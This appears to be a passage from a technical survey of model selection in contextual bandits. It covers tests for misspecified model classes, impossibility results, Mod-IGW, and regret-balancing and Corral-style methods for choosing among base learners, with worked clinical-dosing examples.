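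Krishnamurthy and colleagues also prove that no algorithm of this type can improve on the growth rate $\sqrt{KB}$. Suppose a hospital has four drugs and four equally common types of patient. Each drug has a benefit of 0.8 for a different type of patient and no benefit for the other three types. Every model in the class ignores the patient's type, so the most accurate one predicts 0.2 for every drug.

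Any policy based on these models also ignores the patient's type, and earns 0.2 a round whichever drugs it picks. The best policy earns 0.8, so the learner loses 0.6 a round, and would lose the same amount even if it knew the average benefit of every drug exactly. In the general version, with $K$ actions and $K$ types of context, the loss is $\sqrt{(K-1)B}$ a round. Here $K=4$ and $B=0.12$, which gives $\sqrt{3\times0.12}=0.6$.

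This lower bound applies to learners whose policies use the context only through the predictions of models in the class, and to learners that choose at random among such policies. It covers FALCON and its relatives, greedy algorithms, and Thompson sampling, which draws a model at random according to the learner's current beliefs and acts as if that model were true. Algorithms like LinUCB may not fit this description exactly, because they also use confidence intervals, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues argue informally that they end up with policies that do.

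The restriction matters for deciding whether to abandon a model. If the hospital kept separate records for each type of patient, it would soon find the right drug for each one, and its loss per round would shrink to zero. The lower bound therefore results from continuing to choose policies from a wrong class. Falling back on an earlier policy doesn't remove the bound, because Safe-FALCON's earlier policies come from the same class.

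### What happens after the rejection

Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran Safe-FALCON 50 times on the two-action problem, using a linear model and both versions of the test. The learner rejected the model some time after epoch 12 and returned to an earlier policy. This prevented the rise in average regret per epoch that FALCON+ had shown in later epochs. In each run, regret levelled off at the regret of the policy the learner had chosen.

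This is good evidence that the fallback can stop the oscillation, though only on one small problem where good epochs came before bad ones. The constants from the proof would make the test very slow. For a linear model and a 5% budget, the estimation rate in this simulation is about $6/n$. With the factor of 20.3, a drop of 0.25 within an epoch can't lead to a rejection until the previous epoch has at least 79,000 rounds. A practical version would probably need a smaller factor, chosen by simulation, and the formal guarantee might then not hold.

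A more basic weakness is that the learner stops learning but keeps exploring, because it falls back to the complete randomised policy from the earlier epoch. If that was epoch 11 in the earlier example, $\gamma$ stays at 3.6, and an action that looks worse by 0.2 gets 37% of all later rounds. The learner no longer uses the data it collects on this action.

The three-dose clinic shows how much reward this can lose. Safe-FALCON starts by choosing doses at random, which earns 0.43 a round, and later alternates between doses 1 and 3, which earn 0.2 and 0.3. Once it detects the drop, it returns to an early policy that is close to random. This raises its reward to around 0.4 a round, but giving everyone dose 2 would earn about 0.4 more. Roughly three patients in ten now receive dose 2, and 80% of them benefit, so the records are enough to identify it as the best dose, but the learner never changes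 its policy.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest an improvement that uses such records before a rejection. The learner could reweight data from policies it has followed to estimate the reward of a promising policy it has never followed, and use a lower bound on that estimate as $l_{m-1}$. In the clinic, the learner could estimate from the early random choices alone that giving everyone dose 2 earns close to 0.8. It would then compare its rewards with a value near 0.8 instead of 0.43 and detect the problem much sooner. Krishnamurthy and colleagues don't develop this idea, and they leave continued learning after a rejection to future work.

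The later algorithm in *Proportional Response* also stops updating its exploration policy when its test fails. Stopping is reasonable if the analyst has only one model class and no reason to trust another. *Optimal Model Selection in Contextual Bandits with Many Classes via Offline Oracles* (Krishnamurthy and Athey, 2021) instead assumes that at least one of several classes is well-specified, so the learner can move to a richer class when its test fails.

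## After a rejection, can the learner find a better model without paying for the search?

A learner that has rejected its model class must then choose another. Suppose the analyst has a nested sequence of classes $\mathcal F_1\subset\mathcal F_2\subset\dots\subset\mathcal F_M$ with complexities $d_1<d_2<\dots<d_M$, and at least one of them is well-specified. In the clinic, the sequence might be straight lines followed by parabolas. Let $d_*$ be the complexity of the smallest well-specified class. A learner that knew this class could have regret of about $\sqrt{d_*T}$, ignoring the number of actions, while one that always uses the richest class has about $\sqrt{d_MT}$, which is ten times as much if $d_*=10$ and $d_M=1{,}000$.

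In ordinary prediction, the analyst can fit every class to the same data and compare their errors on held-out data. Not knowing the right class in advance then adds only a logarithmic term to the error. A bandit learner can't use this method, because different classes need different amounts of exploration. If it explores enough to judge the class with 1,000 features, it loses reward unnecessarily when ten features would have been enough. But if it explores only enough for ten, it may not collect enough data to show that ten are too few.

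A weaker goal is regret of order $T^{\alpha}d_*^{1-\alpha}$ for some $\alpha$ between 1/2 and 1. The exponents sum to one, so regret grows more slowly than $T$ whenever $d_*$ does, which is also when a learner that knew the class could succeed. Regret of order $d_*\sqrt T$ doesn't have this property. With $d_*=1{,}000$ and a million rounds, $d_*\sqrt T$ is a million, as large as the number of rounds, while a learner that knew the class would have regret of about 31,600.

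### Detecting a better fit without fitting

The first algorithm to reach the weaker goal came from Foster, Krishnamurthy and Luo (2019), in *Model selection for contextual bandits*. (This is Akshay Krishnamurthy, not the Sanath Kumar Krishnamurthy who co-designed Safe-FALCON.) Their algorithm, ModCB, handles linear classes in which each class adds features to the one before. It starts with the smallest class and proceeds as follows:

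1. In round $t$, pick an action at random with probability $(K/t)^{1/3}$. Otherwise, follow an algorithm that competes with the best policy in the current class even if the class's models are wrong.
2. Use the random picks to estimate how much each richer class would reduce the squared error of the best fit.
3. If the reduction is clearly above zero for some richer class, move to the smallest such class and restart the algorithm there.

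Step 2 is the new idea. Suppose a richer class adds $d$ unit-variance features that are uncorrelated with each other and with the old features. These reduce the squared error by the sum of their squared coefficients. Multiplying each new feature by the observed reward gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of its coefficient, so a single observation is enough to estimate all $d$ coefficients roughly.

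To estimate the sum of the squared coefficients, Foster and colleagues multiply each coefficient's estimate from one observation by its estimate from another, add up the products, and average the totals over all pairs of observations. The noise in two observations is independent, so the products of noise are as likely to be negative as positive and mostly cancel. With $d$ coefficients and $n$ observations, the remaining error is about $\sqrt d/n$. Averaging the estimates over all observations before squaring and adding them would give an error of about $d/n$, because squared noise is never negative and so adds to the total even if every true coefficient is zero. With 1,000 new features and 200 observations, the error is about 0.16 using pairs and about 5 using squared averages, in units of the noise variance.

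The learner can therefore find out that a richer class would fit better long before it can fit that class. At that point it knows that the coefficients aren't all zero, but not their values. Real features are correlated, and correcting for this takes about $d$ contexts, but the learner sees one in every round whether or not it explores.

ModCB makes about $T^{2/3}$ random picks in $T$ rounds, which with two actions is about 19,000 in the first million. If the test hasn't rejected the current class after $T$ rounds, a richer class could reduce the squared error by at most about $\sqrt d/T^{2/3}$. The reward lost per round is at most a multiple of the square root of this, so a missed misspecification adds at most about $T^{2/3}d^{1/4}$ to the total loss over $T$ rounds. As with Safe-FALCON, a wrong class that keeps passing the test can do little harm. With the obvious estimator, the bound would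 be $T^{2/3}d^{1/2}$, whose exponents sum to more than one.

Adding the regret of learning within each class gives a total of at most

$$T^{2/3}\,d_*^{1/3},$$

without constants, logarithms and the dependence on $K$. For $d_*=10$ and a million rounds this is about 21,500, compared with 3,160 for a learner that knew the class and 31,600 for one that used all 1,000 features. A version that explores more has regret of order $T^{3/4}+\sqrt{d_*T}$. It matches the growth rate of a learner that knows the class, but only when $d_*$ is at least $\sqrt T$.

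In a simulation with two actions and 1,000 features, of which the first ten were sufficient, ModCB had lower regret than LinUCB with all the features. It also did better on average than an algorithm set to use only those ten. ModCB usually went on to use more than ten features, but in some runs it stayed with fewer and could learn a nearly optimal policy faster. So the smallest well-specified class isn't always the best one to use.

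The theorem requires features diverse enough that, if the learner picked actions at random, every normalised combination of them would have a mean square of at least some $\lambda>0$. The regret bound grows in proportion to $\lambda^{-3/2}$. Two standardised features with a correlation of 0.99 give $\lambda=0.01$, which makes the bound 1,000 times larger than if they were uncorrelated. Correlations like this are common in real records, where a patient's weight and body mass index, for example, carry much of the same information. When features are nearly redundant, the learner has trouble telling whether a new feature matters or only repeats an old one.

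### When there are only two classes

With two model classes and stronger assumptions, the search can add very little regret. *OSOM* (Chatterji, Muthukumar and Bartlett, 2019) considers a learner that doesn't know whether contexts matter. In the simple model, each action has a fixed mean reward. The complex model adds a linear function of $d$ context features to that mean, with the same coefficients for all actions. The algorithm acts on the simple model until a sequential test finds that ignoring the context would lead to substantial regret. Regret grows only with $\log T$ if the simple model is right, and otherwise is of order $(\sqrt d+\sqrt K)\sqrt T$, the usual rate for a learner that knows the context matters.

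The test detects only those effects of the context that are large enough to affect regret. It tests for harm in the sense used earlier, so a weak effect can go undetected indefinitely without invalidating the guarantee.

The guarantee requires every action's features to vary in all directions, independently of the other actions and of the past. Since the actions share coefficients, the learner can then estimate them from whichever actions it takes, and it needs little deliberate exploration to test the simple model. Foster and colleagues use a weaker condition, requiring the features to vary in all directions only on average over the actions.

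Muthukumar and Krishnamurthy later removed the diversity condition for this two-class problem in *Universal and data-adaptive algorithms for model selection in linear contextual bandits* (2021). Their regret bounds have the form $d^{\alpha}T^{1-\alpha}$, with exponents that again sum to one. They also extended the approach to longer sequences of linear classes, but only under additional assumptions.

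### The open problem

These results left open whether a learner could, in general, do as well as if it knew the right class. Foster, Krishnamurthy and Luo (2020), in *Open Problem*, posed this question at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) and offered $300 for the first solution. They considered nested sets of policies $\Pi_1\subset\dots\subset\Pi_M$ and measured the complexity of a finite set by the logarithm of its size. In the most ambitious version, the goal was regret of order $\sqrt{KT\log|\Pi_m|}$ relative to every set at once, with only a small addition for the number of sets. They would also accept $T^{\alpha}(\log|\Pi_m|)^{1-\alpha}$ for any fixed $\alpha$ below 1, or a proof that no algorithm could achieve it. The easiest version assumed independent contexts and a well-specified reward model.

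If a learner knew the best achievable reward, it could run an ordinary algorithm on a small class and reject the class if the algorithm's rewards fell well short. ModCB works without knowing this reward because, for linear classes with diverse features, the learner can estimate a substitute from relatively few observations.

Marinov and Zimmert (2021) proved in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits* that even the weaker guarantee is impossible, including in the well-specified case with independent contexts. Their counterexample has one very simple class and one very complex class.

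The problem can be described as a choice between medical treatments. A standard treatment always gives a reward of $\tfrac12+\tfrac\Delta4$. There are also two new drugs, exactly one of which works for each patient, and $k$ rules for predicting which one. In one version of the problem, every rule is no better than a coin flip. In the others, one rule is right with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac\Delta2$ and the rest are no better than a coin flip. The simple class contains only the policy of giving everyone the standard treatment, and the complex class adds the $k$ rules.

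When the learner gives a patient either new drug, it finds out at once which rules were right, because if one drug fails, the other would have worked. It learns nothing about the rules from giving the standard treatment. If no rule is good, the learner loses $\Delta/4$ on average each time it tries a new drug. If one is good, it loses $\Delta/4$ on every patient by sticking with the standard treatment.

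When there are many rules, some will have excellent records by luck. Suppose $k$ is about 72 billion, so that $\ln k=25$. After 10,000 trials, the luckiest useless rule will have been right about 53.5% of the time, so a good rule with 52% accuracy doesn't stand out. The learner needs on the order of $\ln k/\Delta^2$ trials to identify the good rule.

ModCB avoids a similar difficulty by detecting that a better model exists before identifying which one it is. Marinov and Zimmert show that this approach doesn't help here, because detecting whether any good rule exists takes as many trials, up to a constant factor, as finding it. To prove this, they had to directly bound how well any test could distinguish the case with no good rule from the cases with one.

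The trade-off follows from the number of trials the learner can afford. Suppose it must keep its regret below $R_1$ in case the standard treatment is best. It can then make about $4R_1/\Delta$ trials, which is too few to find a good rule if $\Delta$ is below roughly $\ln k/R_1$. Missing a rule with an advantage of that size loses about $\Delta T$ in total, so without constants the regret in the other case is

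$$R_2\ \ge\ \frac{T\ln k}{R_1}.$$

For a million rounds and $\ln k=25$, the options are:

| Regret if the standard treatment is best | Worst-case regret if one of the rules is best |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25,000 |
| 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 |

A learner that knew the right class could achieve 1,000 in the first case and 5,000 in the second, but a learner that doesn't know it can achieve only one of the two. The curve has the same shape as Lattimore's trade-off between a favoured action and the others, with the logarithm of the number of policies replacing the number of actions.

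Larger classes make the problem worse. If $\ln k=\sqrt T$, a learner that knew the class would have regret of order $T^{3/4}$, but a learner that keeps its regret near $\sqrt T$ on the simple class can have regret proportional to $T$ on the complex one. This rules out the guarantee with $\alpha=\tfrac12$, and larger classes rule out every other value below 1.

When contexts and rewards are independent draws, Marinov and Zimmert prove the full curve only for algorithms that choose a policy before seeing the context. An algorithm that first checks what the policies recommend might do somewhat better on parts of the curve. But a separate theorem shows that no algorithm can meet the open problem's requirement.

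Marinov and Zimmert use the same construction to settle an older question about prediction problems in which the learner sees every action's loss. They show that regret can't adapt to both the variance of the losses and the number of good actions in the way the question proposed. Freund, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge*, have since proved a bound that adapts to both by weighting the variance differently. They explain that it doesn't contradict Marinov and Zimmert's result, partly because their guarantee takes its strongest form only when the total variance is large, a case the counterexample doesn't cover.

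### The linear case

Linear classes have more structure, but they don't escape the trade-off. Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Pareto Optimal Model Selection in Linear Bandits*, prove that no algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{d_*T}$ for all values of $d_*$ at once, even if the same actions are available in every round. If regret is at most $B$ on all problems with few relevant features, then on some problem with up to $d$ relevant features it is at least

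$$\frac{dT}{1024\,B},$$

provided that $B$ is at least $d$ and the two numbers of features are far enough apart. The constant makes this weak at ordinary horizons. With a million rounds, $d=1{,}000$ and $B=10{,}000$, the bound is below 100. It matters as a statement about growth rates.

The result also rules out the weaker goal of $T^{\alpha}d_*^{1-\alpha}$ if the regret bound must depend at most logarithmically on the number of actions $K$. ModCB doesn't contradict this because its bound grows with the cube root of $K$ and also depends on feature diversity.

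Zhu's dissertation, *Interactive Machine Learning* (2023), contrasts this with the case of a learner that only has to identify the best action at the end. Such a learner can adapt to an unknown class with a modest penalty, since reward lost during the search doesn't count against it.

### Moving up in small steps

The 2024 version of *Towards Costless Model Selection in Contextual Bandits* argues that the impossibility result is too pessimistic. The result's counterexample jumps from a very simple class to a very complex one, and an analyst can usually add classes in between. Krishnamurthy, Propp and Athey give conditions under which adding these classes lets the learner search with little extra regret, and an algorithm, Mod-IGW, that uses those conditions.

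Like FALCON, Mod-IGW works in epochs and chooses actions by inverse-gap weighting. At the end of each epoch, it fits a model by ordinary model selection over all the classes, for example by comparing errors on held-out data. Even early on, this model may come from a complex class. The learner's current class determines only $\gamma$, which controls how much the learner explores.

Each class $i$ has a candidate value $\gamma_i$, calculated from the class's estimation rate as in Safe-FALCON. With the usual rates, a class 16 times as complex has a $\gamma$ a quarter as large, which means more exploration. The learner uses the value for the simplest class it hasn't rejected, so it explores more only after rejecting the simpler classes.

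To test a class, the learner sets aside half of the epoch's data and uses it to estimate the value of many policies in two ways. The first estimate averages the model's predictions for the actions the policy would take. The second reweights the observed rewards, so it approaches the policy's true value even if the model is wrong. The learner rejects the class if the two estimates differ by more than the class's estimation rate allows.

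In the clinic example, the two estimates for giving everyone dose 2 are 0.43 and 0.80, as in Hausman's comparison. The gap is evidence against the line, so the learner switches to the exploration rate for parabolas. Safe-FALCON would instead keep using an early policy from then on.

Two further checks compare models with one another. The first requires the best policy under class $i$'s model to perform well under the model chosen from all classes. The second requires that the exploration policies planned for the next epoch not perform much worse under the previous epoch's model, because the learner would have little data on the actions taken by policies that did.

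The test is less sensitive for policies from much richer classes. If the learner explores at the rate for class $i$, its tolerance for errors in valuing policies from class $j$ is larger by a factor of up to $\sqrt{d_j/d_i}$. For a good policy in a class 256 times as complex, the value estimate could therefore be up to 16 times less certain than the exploration rate allows for. The learner may have explored that policy's actions too little, and its model can still undervalue them when it rejects class $i$.

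After a rejection, ModCB restarts, while Mod-IGW uses what Krishnamurthy and colleagues call self-correction. Epochs normally double in length, but after a rejection Mod-IGW keeps the length fixed for a few epochs, which also keeps the candidate values of $\gamma$ fixed while the learner continues refitting. With a slightly better model, the learner tries neglected good actions more often, which improves the next model.

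In the analysis, each such epoch reduces the factor to about its square root, so two epochs are enough to bring a factor of 16 down to 4 and then to 2. Even if the new class is 65,536 times as complex as the simplest one, the formula gives only three epochs. A restart would return the learner to short epochs and heavy exploration, which is especially wasteful if the horizon is short.

Self-correction repairs the neglect after a rejection, but the rejection itself also has to come quickly. Krishnamurthy and colleagues make two assumptions to ensure this, with a constant $\omega>1$ that the learner doesn't need to know:

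- **Complexity rises gradually.** For each class up to the smallest well-specified one, there is a larger class at most $\omega$ times as complex.
- **Returns diminish.** The gain in the value of the best policy from moving to a class up to $\omega$ times as complex never increases from one class to the next.

Suppose the best policy in a class with $d=4$ earns 0.1 less than $\pi^*$, the smallest well-specified class has $d=64$, and complexities double at each step. The four steps from $d=4$ to $d=64$ gain 0.1 in total, and no step gains more than the one before it, so the first must gain at least 0.025. The learner can find this improvement in the class with $d=8$, for which its current data are nearly adequate. It can therefore learn that it should leave the class with $d=4$ without evaluating the policies with $d=64$.

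### The price of the search

The main theorem measures each class by the reward per round that its best policy loses by comparison with $\pi^*$. Write $\beta_i$ for this loss, which is unrelated to the miss probability $\beta$ in RLB's bound. Take any two classes $i\le j$, where the learner hasn't rejected class $j$ by round $T$. For linear and finite classes, and others with the same fast estimation rate ($\rho=1$ in the paper), the regret is with high probability at most

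$$\frac{K\,d_{i-1}}{\beta_{i-1}^2}+\beta_jT+\sqrt{\frac{d_j}{d_i}}\,\sqrt{K\,d_j\,T},$$

leaving out constants, logarithms and $\omega$.

The first term bounds the number of rounds before the learner rejects class $i-1$. With $K=5$, $d=4$ and $\beta=0.1$, it is

$$\frac{5\times4}{0.1^2}=2{,}000\text{ rounds}.$$

This is the round at which the loss from the class's best policy, $\beta T$, grows to equal the ordinary regret from learning, $\sqrt{KdT}$, with both at 200. If the best policy lost only 0.05 a round, the delay would be 8,000 rounds. The full theorem also multiplies this term by $\omega^2$, so classes that double in complexity raise the delay from 2,000 rounds to 8,000. The regret bound allows for a loss of a full unit of reward in each of these rounds.

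The second term is the loss from a class that the learner still uses, and the third is the cost of learning within it, increased by any earlier lack of exploration. Take five actions and three classes with $d=4$, 8 and 16, whose best policies lose 0.1, 0.02 and nothing. A learner that knew which class to use, and used only that one, would have a bound of $\beta T+\sqrt{KdT}$:

| Rounds | $d=4$, $\beta=0.1$ | $d=8$, $\beta=0.02$ | $d=16$, $\beta=0$ |
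|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 83 | 93 | 126 |
| 2,000 | 400 | 323 | 400 |
| 10,000 | 1,450 | 830 | 890 |
| 100,000 | 11,400 | 4,000 | 2,830 |

The best class changes with the horizon. Earlier algorithms search for the smallest well-specified class, here the third, as soon as possible. Mod-IGW searches for the simplest class whose bias is still smaller than its variance, so it can benefit from the first two classes while they are useful. The gain is modest here, lowering the bound by at most about a third relative to the third class in the rows shown.

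In the long run, the third class is the right one. A learner that knew this from the start would have a bound of about 28,300 after ten million rounds. The theorem gives Mod-IGW three bounds, one for each choice of $i$, and the smallest applies. Starting from the first class adds no delay but doubles the learning term, giving a total of 56,600. Starting from the second adds 2,000 rounds of delay and multiplies the learning term by $\sqrt2$, giving about 42,000. Starting from the third leaves the learning term unchanged but adds the 100,000 rounds needed to detect the small flaw in the second class, giving about 128,300.

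The last bound becomes the smallest only after about 700 million rounds, and from then on the amount the search adds to the bound gradually becomes negligible. So "costless" describes how fast regret grows, and over ten million rounds the search still raises the bound by about half.

The theorem also limits how early the learner can reject a useful approximation. The learner keeps class $j$ for at least about $d_j/B_j$ rounds, where $B_j$ is the squared misspecification error. For the harmless line in the clinic with benefits of 0.20, 0.27 and 0.30, that is $2/0.0001=20{,}000$ rounds. After that, the learner may reject the line even though it recommends the right dose. Such a needless rejection does limited damage when a slightly richer class is available. Here, the learner moves from two parameters to three, which multiplies the reward lost while learning by about $\sqrt{3/2}$, a 22% increase.

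### If the gains don't diminish

The analyst can satisfy the first assumption by adding intermediate classes, which has little downside. The second assumption is empirical. Krishnamurthy and colleagues support it with neural scaling laws, in which prediction error falls as a power of model size, and with the common observation that enlarging decision trees brings diminishing improvements. This evidence is mostly about prediction error, while the assumption concerns the value of the best policy. As a model grows, its predictions can improve steadily without changing any decision, and then many decisions can change at once.

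Suppose drug B helps half of all patients, while drug A helps 80% of those with exactly one of two genetic markers and 20% of everyone else. The markers are independent, and each occurs in half of the patients. A policy that ignores the markers has an average reward of 0.5. So does one that uses only the first marker, because patients with that marker are equally likely to have or lack the second. A policy that uses both markers and their interaction can reach 0.65. The reward rises only after a later addition, so returns don't diminish from one small step to the next.

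The counterexample of Marinov and Zimmert fails in the same way, and adding intermediate classes wouldn't fix it. A class with a million of the 72 billion rules has only about a 1 in 72,000 chance of containing the good one, so the whole gain would most likely come at the last step.

Mod-IGW still has a guarantee in such cases. With a large enough $\omega$, both assumptions hold trivially, and the bound that starts from the first class doesn't contain $\omega$ at all. It gives regret of at most

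$$\sqrt{\frac{d_*}{d_1}}\,\sqrt{K\,d_*\,T}.$$

If the simplest class has $d_1=1$ and the truth requires $d_*=64$, this regret bound is eight times that of a learner that knew the right class. The analyst can lower the multiple by treating every class as if its complexity were at least some $C^2$, which changes the bound to $\max(C,\,d_*/C)\sqrt{KT}$. With $C=8$, the bound on the complex problem matches that of a learner that knew the class, but the bound on the simplest problem is eight times as large as it was before. Varying $C$ gives the trade-off curve of Marinov and Zimmert, so Mod-IGW does no worse than the general limit when the favourable conditions fail.

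All of this assumes that at least one class is well-specified. If even the richest class is wrong, the learner eventually runs out of better classes and the theorem no longer applies. Marinov and Zimmert reach the same curve without a misspecification test by running a separate algorithm for each class under a master algorithm. Their method doesn't require nested classes, and it relies on the algorithms' losses rather than any model's accuracy.

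## Can a learner test whole algorithms by the rewards they earn?

All the tests so far examine one learner's models or compare its rewards with its past rewards. An alternative is to run several complete learning algorithms, called base learners, and compare the rewards they earn. In each round, a higher-level algorithm picks one base learner, takes the action it recommends, and passes the reward back to that base learner only. The base learners may use different model classes, explore at different rates or assume different values of $\varepsilon$. The higher-level algorithm uses only their rewards, so it doesn't need any information about how they work.

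A fair test of whole algorithms by their rewards has to allow for the reward that a sound algorithm gives up while it is still learning. Algorithms improve as they gather data, and one that explores widely at first may trail for hundreds of rounds before it overtakes the rest. The learner therefore can't simply keep the algorithm with the highest average reward so far.

### Testing a claimed regret bound

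Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues (2020), in *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL*, give each base learner $i$ a claimed regret bound $R_i(n)$, the most regret it should have after $n$ plays. The bound usually comes from a theorem that assumes the learner's model is right. They call a learner well-specified if its actual regret stays within the bound. A learner can therefore meet this definition with a false but harmless model, or fail it with a correct one if the analyst sets the bound too low.

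Let $\mu^*$ be the average reward of the best policy. No base learner can earn more than $\mu^*$ a round except by luck, so each one's average reward gives a lower limit on $\mu^*$. A well-specified base learner also gives an upper limit, because it falls short of $\mu^*$ by at most its claimed regret per round. If one base learner's upper limit is below another's lower limit, its claim must be false. Write $U_i$ for the total reward of base learner $i$ over its $n_i$ plays and $w_i$ for a confidence width. The algorithm then eliminates $i$ if

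$$\frac{U_i}{n_i}+\frac{R_i(n_i)}{n_i}+w_i\ <\ \max_j\Big(\frac{U_j}{n_j}-w_j\Big).$$

The width is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln(M\ln n_i/\delta)/n_i}$, where $M$ is the number of base learners. It accounts for a check after every round, so the probability of ever eliminating a well-specified base learner is at most $\delta$.

Suppose two base learners have average rewards of 0.50 and 0.60 after 10,000 plays each, and each has a claimed regret bound of $\sqrt n$ after $n$ plays, or 0.01 a round here. With confidence widths of $2/\sqrt n$, or 0.02, the first has an upper limit of $0.50+0.01+0.02=0.53$. The second has a lower limit of $0.60-0.02=0.58$, so the test eliminates the first. If the averages were the same after only 100 plays each, the regret bound would allow 0.1 a round and the widths would be 0.2. The limits would then be 0.80 and 0.40, and the first base learner would stay. With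 the same averages, elimination becomes possible after about 2,500 plays each.

The test can catch an error that a learner working alone would miss, as in a clinic that has always given dose 3. Suppose a second base learner estimates each dose separately and earns an average reward of 0.75, while the straight-line learner averages 0.30. With the same claims and widths, the algorithm can eliminate the straight-line learner after each has chosen doses for about 125 patients. The straight-line learner never has to try dose 2, because the other base learner does.

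This comparison needs contexts that come from one distribution, because the two averages come from different rounds. If one base learner happened to treat sicker patients, its average could be low even if its policy were good. When contexts may arrive in any order, Pacchiano and colleagues choose the base learner at random in each round and change the test. In their version for linear models, every base learner supplies a lower limit on the reward of the action it would have taken, even in rounds when another learner played. The algorithm can then compare limits for the same contexts.

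### Balancing the claims

In every round, the algorithm plays the base learner with the smallest claimed regret so far, which keeps the claimed regrets within one unit of each other. If one base learner has a claimed regret of $\sqrt n$ after $n$ plays and another has $3\sqrt n$, the first gets nine times as many rounds. After 10,000 rounds, the first has been played 9,000 times and the second 1,000 times, and both have a claimed regret of about 95.

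If every claim is true, the total regret is at most $M$ times the smallest regret that any base learner claims for playing every round. Here that limit is 200, and the two claims add up to 190. Balancing also tests ambitious claims quickly, because a base learner that claims almost no regret receives most of the rounds and soon has to earn rewards that match its claim.

A cautious claim is hard to refute, but a base learner that makes one gets few plays. The most cautious claim, one unit a round, is always true when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no test can eliminate the base learner that makes it.

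### What can a bad base learner cost while it passes?

Let $\star$ denote a well-specified base learner, and suppose that a bad one, $i$, is still passing the test. Its average reward can't then be far below that of $\star$, which in turn can't be far below $\mu^*$. Combining this with the balanced claims, Pacchiano and colleagues show that the regret of $i$ is at most

$$1+\Big(\frac{n_i}{n_\star}+1\Big)R_\star(n_\star)$$

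plus an allowance for noise. The claim of $i$ itself has dropped out, so this holds even if that claim is absurdly low.

Suppose the bad base learner is the one with the claimed bound of $\sqrt n$. Ignoring noise, it can have lost at most about 950 after 10,000 rounds, ten times its claimed bound. With widths of $2/\sqrt n$, another 1,500 or so could go undetected because of noise. Both amounts grow as $\sqrt T$, so after a million rounds the most it could have lost is less than 0.03 a round. As with Safe-FALCON, passing the test is evidence that the rewards are acceptable, whatever the reason.

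For claims of the form $d_i\sqrt n$, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret theorem gives a total of at most

$$\big(M+\sqrt{M_{\text{bad}}}\;d_\star\big)\,d_\star\sqrt T$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $M_{\text{bad}}$ is the number of misspecified base learners and $d_\star$ belongs to the best well-specified one. That base learner alone would have a bound of $d_\star\sqrt T$, so the expression in brackets is the price of not knowing which one it is.

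Searching over algorithms can loosen the bound considerably. Take ten copies of OFUL that use the first 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 features, and suppose that 16 features are enough. Three copies have too few features, so the search multiplies the bound of the 16-feature copy by $10+16\sqrt3\approx38$. Using all 1,024 features from the start would multiply it by 64, so the search is still worthwhile. If 64 features are needed, the search multiplies the bound of the 64-feature copy by about 153, while using all 1,024 features multiplies it by only 16, so the analyst would have a better guarantee without the search.

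Pacchiano and colleagues prove a bound that is better in the long run when every misspecified base learner loses at least a fixed amount $\Delta$ per round. The algorithm then eliminates each of these learners after a limited number of plays, and the extra factor in the regret bound eventually falls to $M$. But the regret from before elimination grows with $d_\star^4/\Delta$, so in the example with 16 features and $\Delta=0.1$, the new bound becomes smaller than the earlier one only after about 20 million rounds.

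### Guessing the size of the misspecification error

Balancing can also help when $\varepsilon$ is unknown. The analyst runs several copies of the same algorithm, each with its own guess $\varepsilon_i$ and a claimed bound of

$$d\sqrt n+\varepsilon_i\sqrt d\,n.$$

Guesses at or above the true error give true claims. Those that are too low may give false ones, which the test can detect.

For the linear bandit, the first guess is $1/\sqrt d$, which allows at least one unit of regret per round and so can't fail. Each later guess is half the one before. The series stops once the misspecification term is no larger than the learning term over the whole horizon, because a lower guess would barely improve the bound. With $d=25$ and a million rounds, seven guesses are enough, from 0.2 down to about 0.003.

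If the true $\varepsilon$ is 0.002, the last guess is adequate and its claim is about 41,000, compared with 35,000 for a learner that knew $\varepsilon$. The theorem multiplies the claim by the number of copies, seven, which gives about 284,000 before constants and logarithms. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, the result is slightly more than a million, so the guarantee is vacuous at this horizon. The bound grows at the right rate, but the factor of seven makes it much larger when even the best copy loses reward in every round.

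A low guess can also pass the test because the model's error is harmless. In the clinic with benefits of 0.20, 0.27 and 0.30, a copy may assume no misspecification and its claim may still hold, in which case the test doesn't make the algorithm switch to a copy that explores more.

### Hedging without a test

Foster and colleagues also run copies with different guesses in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, but they never reject a copy. Their method builds on Corral, a 2017 algorithm that treats the choice of base learner as its own bandit problem. A master algorithm gives each base learner a probability, draws one each round, and adjusts the probabilities according to the losses. The method needs about $\log T$ guesses for $T$ rounds, or 13 for a million rounds, with each guess smaller than the last by a factor of $e\approx2.7$.

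The danger is that a good base learner has a bad start. Its probability falls, it then sees little data, and it therefore learns too slowly to recover. Suppose its probability has dropped to 1%. Each observation it receives now has to stand for 100 rounds, which makes its estimates much noisier. If $\rho$ is the inverse of the lowest probability it has had, its regret, weighted in the same way, is bounded by

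$$\frac32\sqrt\rho\,\sqrt{dT\cdot\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)}+\Big(\frac{\varepsilon_i}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon_i}\Big)\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T,$$

averaged over the algorithm's random choices and apart from a smaller term of order $\varepsilon T$. At 1%, $\sqrt\rho$ is 10. On its own, this would ruin the guarantee.

Foster and colleagues use a master algorithm whose regret bound contains the first term with a minus sign. The total regret is the master's regret relative to the best base learner plus that base learner's weighted regret, so the negative term cancels the first term in the base learner's regret. The analyst has to give the master the size of the first term in advance. In most selection problems, this would require knowing which base learner is best, which is what the master is meant to find out. Here the size depends only on $d$, $T$ and the regression method,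 which are the same for every copy. Only the second term contains $\varepsilon$, and $\rho$ doesn't multiply that term.

The second term also gives the cost of a poor guess. The factor in brackets is 2 for a perfect guess, about 3.1 for a guess that is off by a factor of $e$, and 10.1 for one that is ten times too high or too low. One of the 13 guesses is always close enough, unless $\varepsilon$ is so small that it hardly matters. For linear models, the final bound is

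$$d\sqrt T\log T+\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T,$$

without constants. Not knowing $\varepsilon$ adds only a logarithm to the learning term.

| | Balancing with elimination | Hedging in the style of Corral |
|---|---|---|
| Who plays next | The base learner with the smallest claimed regret | A random draw from changing probabilities |
| What happens to a poor base learner | It leaves for good once its claim fails | It keeps a small probability |
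| Contexts | Independent draws, unless the analyst changes the test | Any sequence fixed in advance |
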